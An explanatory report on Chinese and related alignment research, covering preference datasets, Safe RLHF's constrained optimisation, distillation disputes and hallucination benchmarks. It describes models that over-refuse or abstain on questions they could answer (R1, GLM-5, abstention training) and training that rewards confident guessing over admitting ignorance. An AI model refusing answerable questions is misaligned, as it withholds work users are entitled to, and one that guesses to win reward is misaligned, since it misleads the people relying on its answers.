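The TaP team took 724 subjects from the Chinese education ministry's catalogue of undergraduate degrees and had GPT-4 write questions on each. It then collected answers from 65 models, sorted the answers into five groups by similarity and kept one from each group. It always kept GPT-4's own answer. GPT-4 compared the remaining answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and scored them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

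The team trained five models on each dataset with both DPO and PPO. These are the overall scores out of 10 on AlignBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, for models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on public data:

| Model | Huozi, DPO | Pairs, DPO | TaP, DPO | Huozi, PPO | Pairs, PPO | TaP, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.55 | 4.51 | 5.55 | 5.66 |
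| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.96 | 5.21 | 5.43 | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.79 | 4.50 | 3.66 | 4.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.58 | 4.59 | 5.22 | 4.25 | 4.77 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.82 | 5.90 | 6.42 | 5.75 | 6.18 | 6.51 |

TaP ranks first in every row, but the results probably exaggerate its advantage somewhat. GPT-4 wrote the questions and chose the preferred answers, and GPT-4o, a closely related model, graded the results. The team also repeated the experiment with models that had first been fine-tuned on TaP's own answers. GPT-4o ranked TaP first in all 20 comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 ranked it first in 15 when grading the same models. TaP is also far larger than the other two sets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the quality of its judgements from the effect of their number.

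The choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching from Chinese-DPO-Pairs to TaP raised the score under DPO by 0.52 points, while switching from DPO to PPO on TaP added only 0.09. Llama trained on Chinese-DPO-Pairs is a clear exception, scoring 0.89 points lower with PPO than with DPO.

Jin and colleagues also asked three doctoral students to judge 300 pairs. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time and with GPT-4 79% to 89% of the time. The AI judges agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time. These figures suggest that AI feedback is reliable, although some of the agreement among models may come from shared biases, such as favoring the same style of answer. The four criteria did not include harmlessness, so a laboratory could train on TaP and get much better scores in Chinese while adding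 almost no deliberate safety training.

### Peking University's safety datasets

Peking University's safety-tuning group has put more work than most groups into data about harm. It released its first large dataset, BeaverTails, in July 2023. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the helpfulness scores were not significantly correlated with the safety labels, which suggests the two rankings measured different things.

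PKU-SafeRLHF followed in June 2024. It has 44,600 prompts, safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Models generated most of the prompts, and small fine-tuned Llama models generated the answers. More than 28 people labelled the data together with an AI system, and Ji and colleagues found that this joint labelling made the labels more consistent.

The group expanded the harm categories to 19, including endangering national security, disrupting public order, privacy violation, cybercrime and animal abuse. It also added three levels of severity. People can recover from a minor harm without outside help, while a severe harm threatens whole groups and needs a national or international response. The group drew on American and European examples for these levels, including film and video-game ratings, US emergency management and Anthropic's Responsible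 Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous AI models. Anthropic's policy thus influenced a Chinese dataset without any transfer of code or weights.

Ji and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF labels to train a filter for unsafe answers. On their test it was 93% accurate, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 53% for OpenAI's Moderation API. OpenAI's tool flagged only 5% of the answers the group had labeled unsafe, though 96% of the answers it flagged did have that label. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of harm, since OpenAI built its tool around five broad categories. Developers who train on PKU-SafeRLHF adopt the Peking University definitions of harm.

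### Safe RLHF step by step

Safe RLHF, developed by Dai and colleagues, trains models on separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall preference, so each person has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately.

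The team trains two models on the answers. The reward model $R$ learns helpfulness with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model $C$ learns harm, and gives higher scores to more harmful answers:

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first part ranks the two answers. The second part fixes the zero point, so that harmful answers get positive costs and harmless ones get negative costs. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of 2, the second part adds 0.13 to the loss, compared with 2.13 if the cost is −2. An ordinary preference model has no such zero point, so it can rank two dangerous answers, but its scores don't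 show that both are unacceptable.

The policy then has to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To solve this, the team uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that training adjusts as it goes:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \lambda J_C\Big)$$

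In effect, each answer gets the score $R - \lambda C$. Suppose a user asks how to make chlorine gas from household cleaners. A detailed recipe has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the recipe scores 2.6 and the refusal 0.7, so training favours the recipe. With $\lambda$ at 1, the recipe scores −1 and the refusal 2.5.

Nobody has to pick the right weight in advance. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension of the method to images, gives the update rule as

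$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a running average of recent costs serves as the estimate of $J_C$. If the model's answers are too harmful on average, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once they are within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness again.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but that was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint while giving some very harmful answers. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −1 each and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the constraint when $d$ is zero.

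### Results and use elsewhere

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA. From the second round, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. Human judges marked 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. Its Elo rating, a score based on wins in pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.

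The team also tried fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle values still did worse than Safe RLHF. These are good results, but Alpaca-7B was an easy starting point. It gave harmful answers about half the time, so it had more room to improve than a commercial model that already refuses most harmful requests. The team also wrote much of the test itself, and every conversation had only one question and one answer.

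Other researchers have used Safe RLHF mostly as a starting point for new algorithms. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the separate reward and cost models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing that the trained model is safe, and adds a statistical guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It also lists SafeDPO, which pursues the same goal without reinforcement learning.

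Commercial use is harder to find. Baichuan 2 shared several co-authors with Safe RLHF but used one reward model for both helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used separate models for the two in R1, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because Meta had done the same for Llama 2 before Safe RLHF appeared. The group's data and its idea of separate labels seem to have spread more widely than the constraint and its multiplier.

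### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation trains a model on a teacher model's answers rather than on a judge's choices between answers. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way, training LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for under $500. Alpaca had therefore already learned from OpenAI's model when Peking University began its safety training with it.

A student model can learn from a teacher model in two main ways. If the teacher's weights are open, the student's developers can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, so the student can learn that a second choice was nearly as good as the first. A closed model usually provides only the text it generates. *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reviews the evidence on what passes from teacher to student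 in each case. Anthropic's Claude wrote the review, which is a reason for some caution because Anthropic is a party to the dispute over distillation.

Style passes most easily from teacher to student. In a 2023 experiment described in the review, student models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but closed little or none of the gap in factual accuracy outside the topics they had trained on. Such a student can sound as reliable as its teacher while being much less accurate. It can also repeat the teacher's mistakes, since ordinary distillation treats a confident wrong answer the same as a right one. In some experiments, students also picked up traits that were not visible in the training text, but mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

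The evidence on whether student models inherit refusals looks contradictory. Text from a teacher model can carry its refusal patterns, according to Hetzscholdt, but safety behaviour is also the easiest trait to remove. The result probably depends largely on which answers the developer collects. A student can imitate refusals if they are in its training set, but one trained only on successful coding tasks sees none and may become better at writing code of all kinds, including harmful code. In either case, the student does not inherit the filters placed around the teacher.

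### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had obtained access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Alleged targets |
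| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the total, but its share is the most relevant to alignment. In the grading tasks, Claude allegedly served as a reward model, so its judgements could have influenced which answers DeepSeek's model was trained to give. The other two companies seem to have mainly wanted to teach their models skills. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

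None of the three had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported the story. DeepSeek had earlier told *Nature*'s reviewers, in its replies about R1, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute as one over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The US government then took up the accusations. OpenAI had already sent Congress a memo in February, which Mahmood cited in written testimony on distillation. In an April memo, the White House accused groups mostly based in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. China's embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously, according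 to TechRadar.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Lawfare noted that Washington had planned to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist that month but did not do so.

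By September the alleged numbers were much larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and at the peak it counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies.

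That same month three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day. It argued that developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation to learn from one another's models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The dispute came shortly before planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

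Large-scale querying probably took place. Anthropic's account is specific, and hundreds of requests per account per day look automated. But outsiders can't check its logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used its February post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Resellers mix many customers' traffic, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba.

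How much the Chinese models gained from distillation is less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The advisory's word "core" also seems too strong for companies that invented training methods now used at Meta and Mistral, although a laboratory can both do original research and copy a rival's outputs.

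Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled without its permission. It also says, without giving figures, that its own research found a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges barely touch those subjects. If that is right, the student gets the teacher's general ability without the training and filters that limit its misuse.

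### Distillation with permission

Anthropic and the US agencies both acknowledge that distillation is legitimate when the teacher model's owner allows it. In the simplest case, a laboratory distils its own models, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. An owner can also give permission through a licence. DeepSeek released R1 under an MIT licence that lets anyone train on the model's outputs, so developers can do this without using fake accounts or breaking terms of use.

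The terms of closed models usually forbid using their outputs to build competitors, but developers in both the US and China have often ignored them. A 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text datasets found that many popular fine-tuning collections were made with OpenAI models under such terms. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation when that report appeared in August.

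Open distillation is also used to train American models on the outputs of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's outputs to train Llama base models to reason, and anyone can download the resulting models.

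## Reducing hallucination: tests, training methods and results

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its source. A model can hallucinate less by learning more facts or by declining to answer more often. In 2026 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 improved because it had learned more facts, while Z.ai's GLM-5 improved because it declined to answer more often. DeepSeek's V4 models almost always answered, even when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

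Inaccurate or false content was Chinese users' most common complaint about AI applications, at 42.2%, in a survey that Ma cites in *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论*, a *Global Times* report on an expert discussion.

### Three kinds of error

- A factual error comes from the model's memory. Asked when Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered chlorine, the model answers 1784 instead of 1774.
- A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond a document that the model has in front of it. A user pastes in the label of a bathroom cleaner that warns against using it on marble, and the model's summary recommends it for marble.
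- An image error describes something that is not in the picture, such as a window in a photograph of a windowless bathroom.

Shi Lin, a safety specialist at the government-affiliated think tank China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), makes much the same distinction in Ma's report. Shi also counts self-contradiction as a faithfulness error, for example when a model supports a view and then rejects it in its next answer.

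A true statement can still be a faithfulness error. For example, a summary of a bleach label is unfaithful if it adds that bleach contains sodium hypochlorite when the label does not mention it. Improving a model's knowledge therefore reduces factual errors but may not reduce faithfulness errors.

Factual errors are often hard to spot because they are so specific. *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* (Shen and Zhang, 2025), a Tsinghua University presentation on DeepSeek and hallucination, includes an example in which the model was asked how DeepSeek had been used in finance. It answered that a leading bank, which it did not name, had used DeepSeek to cut its bad-loan ratio by 4.2 percentage points. A reader could easily assume from the decimal place that someone had measured the reduction.

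### Why training can reward guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Training therefore favours guessing, even though the guess is wrong 80% of the time.

A penalty for errors can reverse this. With a chance $p$ of being right and a penalty $k$ for being wrong, a guess earns on average

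$$p - (1-p)\,k$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is $0.2 - 0.8k$, which falls below zero once $k$ exceeds 0.25. In general, guessing has a positive expected score only if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such a penalty, so its correctness reward treated a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance alike. This does little harm in mathematics, where another attempt may succeed, but reasoning cannot supply a date the model never learned.

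Public tests create the same incentive. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites work from OpenAI that attributes persistent hallucination partly to benchmarks that count only correct answers. A laboratory that wants a high score on such a benchmark has no reason to teach its model to abstain.

The penalty helps only if the model is more confident when it is more likely to be right. A model that is equally confident about everything will answer every question or none, depending on the penalty. Abstention training therefore has to teach the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

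### Tests built in China

Chinese researchers built several of the early hallucination tests, partly because English ones had little to say about Chinese history, customs or news.

| Test | Makers | Size | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (2023) | Renmin University and the University of Montreal | 35,000 examples | Whether a model can recognise a hallucination |
| HalluQA (2023) | Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 450 questions | Resistance to common misconceptions, and knowledge of facts |
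| UHGEval (2023) | Renmin University, a Shanghai research institute and Xinhua | Over 5,000 news items | Errors in freely written text |
| Chinese SimpleQA (2024) | Alibaba | 3,000 questions | Short factual answers |

HaluEval mostly tests whether a model can tell true answers from plausible false ones that ChatGPT was prompted to write. ChatGPT itself correctly classified 62.6% of answers to factual questions, where guessing would give 50%. The dataset also includes ChatGPT's replies to 5,000 ordinary requests, and human annotators found hallucinations in about 19.5% of them.

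Fudan's team wrote the HalluQA questions to fool existing models. Of the 24 models the team tested, 18 answered fewer than half the questions without hallucinating. The best, Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, did so for 69%.

UHGEval uses a task closer to ordinary writing. It gives models the beginning of a Xinhua news story, lets them continue it, and marks the false keywords in the result. This takes more work than grading short answers, but short-answer tests miss errors that build up over a paragraph.

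Each question in Chinese SimpleQA has one short, stable answer, which makes grading easy. At its launch, only two models scored above 60%: OpenAI's o1-preview with 63.8% and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k with 61.9%. Alibaba's team found that post-training usually made models less accurate than their pretrained versions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the short-answer format to safety topics. Its team came from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University, so a company and a state-linked institute were agreeing on what counts as a correct answer.

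### CAICT's results for fifteen models

CAICT runs a regular safety benchmark with an industry alliance. *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that the benchmark's 8 May 2025 update covered only hallucination. Another issue, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, notes that all fifteen models in CAICT's published results had hallucination rates above 10%, although the rates varied widely.

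CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) repeats the figure of over 10% for language models and gives over 30% for models that also handle images or sound. It recommends checking answers for factual errors against authoritative sources and standard question-and-answer pairs. To check faithfulness, the tester compares the answer with the user's request and the earlier conversation.

CAICT does not name the company behind each score, so buyers can't use the results to choose a model and laboratories face little public pressure from them. The results do show that the problem was industry-wide in early 2025.

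CAICT also argues that gains in creative tasks such as mathematical reasoning and coding often come with less factual accuracy. At the University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, compared 37 Chinese and American models, 15 of them reasoning models, on factual and faithfulness errors. However, several reasoning models, including Qwen 3 in thinking mode, hallucinated less than general-purpose ones, according to HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5 took the top two places. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model, and DeepSeek's models were relatively weak. The models were generally better at staying faithful to a document than at getting facts right.

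### Teaching a model to abstain

Abstention training starts by finding out what a particular model knows. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), a Fudan team used questions from TriviaQA, an American collection of about 95,000 trivia questions with answers. Its method had three steps:

1. Ask Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model each question ten times.
2. If it answers correctly often enough, keep a correct answer as the training example. Otherwise, replace the answer with a statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge.
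3. Fine-tune the model on the result, with or without preference tuning afterwards.

On about 79% of test questions, the best version either answered correctly or declined because it could not answer. The original model did much worse when it was only prompted to admit ignorance.

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model declined some questions it could have answered. Preference tuning reduced this, since the training pairs can rank a correct answer above an unnecessary refusal. The strictness of the second step also matters, because if the model has to be right ten times out of ten, it will learn to decline a question that it gets right nine times.

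The labels are specific to one model. A question that is too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model may be easy for one a hundred times larger, and training the larger model on the same labels would teach it to answer "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly. Other developers should therefore use the procedure to build their own dataset, which is much less convenient than reusing a preference dataset such as UltraFeedback.

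### Preference pairs from factual errors

Ordinary preference data can make hallucination worse, as when Fudan's reward model gave a higher score to an invented biography of the gymnast Zou Kai. A lab can instead use DPO on pairs in which the answer with fewer factual errors is labeled as the better one.

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so DPO makes the mistakes in the preferred answer more likely and the true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed this in *Mask-DPO* (2025). An automatic annotator labels each sentence as true or false, and training then ignores the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true ones in the rejected answer.

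With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct statements on the laboratory's own test rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 53.4% without this training. On biographies, which the training data did not target, the score rose only from 30.3% to 39.4%, so the training helps with new subjects too, but much less.

It is difficult to tell which released chat models were trained on this kind of data. Alibaba's reward model for Qwen2.5, for example, scored truthfulness together with several other qualities, so the separate effect of scoring truthfulness is unknown.

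### Correcting the false part: RLHF-V

The clearest example of a hallucination method moving from a paper to a released Chinese model comes from vision models. In *RLHF-V* (2023), researchers at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore asked annotators to correct a model's image descriptions instead of ranking them. If the model wrote "a white bath, a window and two towels" about a bathroom with no window, the annotator changed "a window" to "a mirror" and left the rest alone. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one.

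Such a pair contains more information than a ranking of two complete descriptions, because the mistake is the only difference between its two texts. Complete descriptions may also differ in length, style and many details, so a ranking doesn't identify which difference made one of them better.

The team also changed DPO to give the corrected words more weight. It replaced the log-probability of an answer with

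$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p_t \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log p_t\Big), \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{changed}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $n$ counts the tokens of each kind. In a description of 20 tokens with 2 corrected, the corrected ones normally make up 10% of the total weight. If $\gamma$ is 5, they make up 10 parts out of 28, or 36%.

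Training on 1,400 corrected examples cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. This beat LLaVA-RLHF, an American-led method that used 10,000 human comparisons. A small team could afford to collect 1,400 examples, and the researchers published theirs.

RLHF-V training was part of MiniCPM-V 2.0, released in April 2024, about four months after the paper. The MiniCPM-V vision models are small enough to run on phones and come from the Beijing startup ModelBest and Tsinghua's language-processing group, which had worked on RLHF-V.

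### Replacing the annotators: RLAIF-V

The next version, *RLAIF-V* (2024), replaced human corrections with judgements by an open-weight model.

1. The model writes several descriptions of the same image under the same settings, so that they differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each description into short claims, such as "there is a window".
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, which an open-weight vision model answers by looking at the image.
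4. The description with fewer doubtful claims wins the pair. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the process starts again with the improved model.

The third step works because checking one claim is much easier than judging a whole paragraph. A judge that cannot reliably rank two long descriptions can often correctly check a single claim, such as whether there is a window.

The team released about 83,000 pairs. Training reduced mentions of absent objects by 80.7% and overall hallucination by 33.7% in LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter American model. Mentions of absent objects are the easiest errors to turn into yes-or-no questions, and the method reduced other errors less, such as those about relationships between objects.

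ModelBest and Tsinghua used RLAIF-V in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in May 2024, and later MiniCPM-V models kept the method. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had a hallucination rate of 10.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 13.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Object HalBench tests whether the objects in a description are really in the image, but it does not penalize a model for leaving things out, so a shorter and vaguer description can get a better score.

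### Factuality rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers can add an abstention option to GRPO by changing little more than the reward. Suppose the model answers a factual question four times, giving one correct answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The table compares the usual correctness reward with one that subtracts a point for errors.

| Answer | Usual reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
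| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (two answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under the usual reward, GRPO discourages the honest answer, "I don't know", exactly as much as the false ones. With the penalty, GRPO encourages "I don't know", though less than the correct answer. If the other three answers had all been correct, "I don't know" would have scored lowest in the group and training would have discouraged it.

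*TruthRL* (2025), by researchers at Meta and the University of Virginia, used this three-way reward. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it cut hallucinations by 28.9% and raised the team's combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%, with gains on both Qwen and Llama models. Developers outside China usually use GRPO for reasoning and code, but *TruthRL* used it to improve truthfulness, though still by the American team's own standard.

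For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a reward for faithfulness. It trained a judge to check each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the context did not support. This suits agents, which read web pages and tool outputs and then report what they contain. Moonshot's technical report gives no figure for the judge's separate effect. The judge may sometimes have worked against K2's other rubrics, which could favour confident answers.

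A reward of this kind depends on the accuracy of its fact-checker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at South China University of Technology, used GRPO to train a checker that is given only a question and an answer, without documents or access to the model that wrote the answer (*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, 2026). The checker chooses criteria, weights them and scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each. For the claim that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, it gave factual grounding a weight of 60%, identified the real host as St. Moritz in Switzerland, and gave the answer a 1.

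Yang and colleagues trained a hallucination checker without human labels for hallucinations. They took questions with known answers, had a model write various replies, and measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the known answer. They converted this similarity to a target score, so 0.83 became 8, then used GRPO to reward the checker for scores close to the target. This saves on labeling, but similarity is an imperfect substitute for truth, since "1774" and "1784" can score as similar when only one is correct. A checker without sources also has to know the right answer already.

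### Retrieval

Retrieval finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, without changing the model's weights. On Chinese SimpleQA, Alibaba's team found that retrieval reduced the gap between GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-3B from 42.4 percentage points to 9.3. For short factual questions, a search engine can make up for most of the knowledge that a small model lacks compared with a much larger one.

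Retrieval also helps with checking answers. HaluEval reports that giving ChatGPT relevant facts raised its accuracy at recognising false answers from 62.6% to 76.8%. Asking it to reason step by step without those facts lowered its accuracy slightly, to 59.6%.

The method replaces one risk with another, that the model may misreport the documents it finds. The search itself can also go wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to understand an acronym in the question. A model that cannot identify the limits of its knowledge will also search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should.

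DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all offer web search in their chat products. Like service-side filters, the search does not come with the model weights, so someone who runs only the weights sees more of the model's mistakes than a user of the official app does.

### DeepSeek-R1's mixed record

R1 reasoned better than V3, the DeepSeek model it came from, but its summaries were less faithful to the source documents. Vectara, an American company that sells document-search software, has models summarise short documents and uses a detector to find statements the documents do not support. In January 2025 Vectara found such statements in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

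Many of R1's extra statements were true. Vectara later described the model as too helpful, because it added background that the document did not contain. Such additions are still a failure in a summary of a contract or a medical record, where the reader needs to know what the document says, but they are less alarming than a fourfold rise in falsehoods would be.

On questions from memory, R1 did better than V3 in English and worse in Chinese:

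| Test | V3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (English), correct answers | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, correct answers | 68.0% | 63.7% |

DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score on Chinese SimpleQA mainly to refusals. After safety training, R1 declined to answer some of the questions, and without that training it would have scored over 70%. Counting only correct answers treats a refusal the same as a made-up answer, so the score understated how many questions R1 could answer correctly.

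R1's training probably contributed to its weakness in summaries, because nothing in its long reasoning stage rewarded keeping to a source text. DeepSeek reported that its May 2025 update, R1-0528, reduced hallucinations by 45% to 50% in rewriting, summarising and reading comprehension. That would lower R1's 14.3% rate to between 7% and 8%, still about twice V3's. DeepSeek did not publish the training change behind the improvement, so other laboratories had to find their own method to reproduce it.

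### AA-Omniscience: who knows more and who abstains

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and abstention separately. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and their instructions say that declining is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues define the main score, which runs from −100 to 100, as

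$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

This gives errors a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A rate of 94% therefore means that when the model lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one, not that 94% of all its answers are false.

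At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking were among the most accurate, but Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Meta's smaller and older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher overall than the Kimi K2 models because it hallucinated less.

The next table gives results from the original version of the test for models released between April and July 2026. V4-Pro's accuracy is calculated from its other two scores.

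| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April) | 37% | 96% | −23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (July) | 37% | 84% | −16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 43% | 94% | −10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.2% | 29.4% | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.1% | 28.1% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 51% | 18 |

Z.ai made its big change with GLM-5 in February. Artificial Analysis reported in its review that the score rose from −36 for GLM-4.7 to −1, and that the hallucination rate fell by 56 percentage points because the model abstained more. If GLM-5 could answer about a quarter of the questions, as GLM-5.1 could, the lower hallucination rate alone would have raised the score by about 42 points. The score rose by only 35, so GLM-5 probably gave slightly fewer correct answers than GLM-4.7. It may have abstained on some questions that it could have answered.

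GLM-5.2 attempted only 47% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). It answered fewer questions correctly than V4-Flash, but it got about 21% of all questions wrong, compared with 53% for the July version of V4-Flash.

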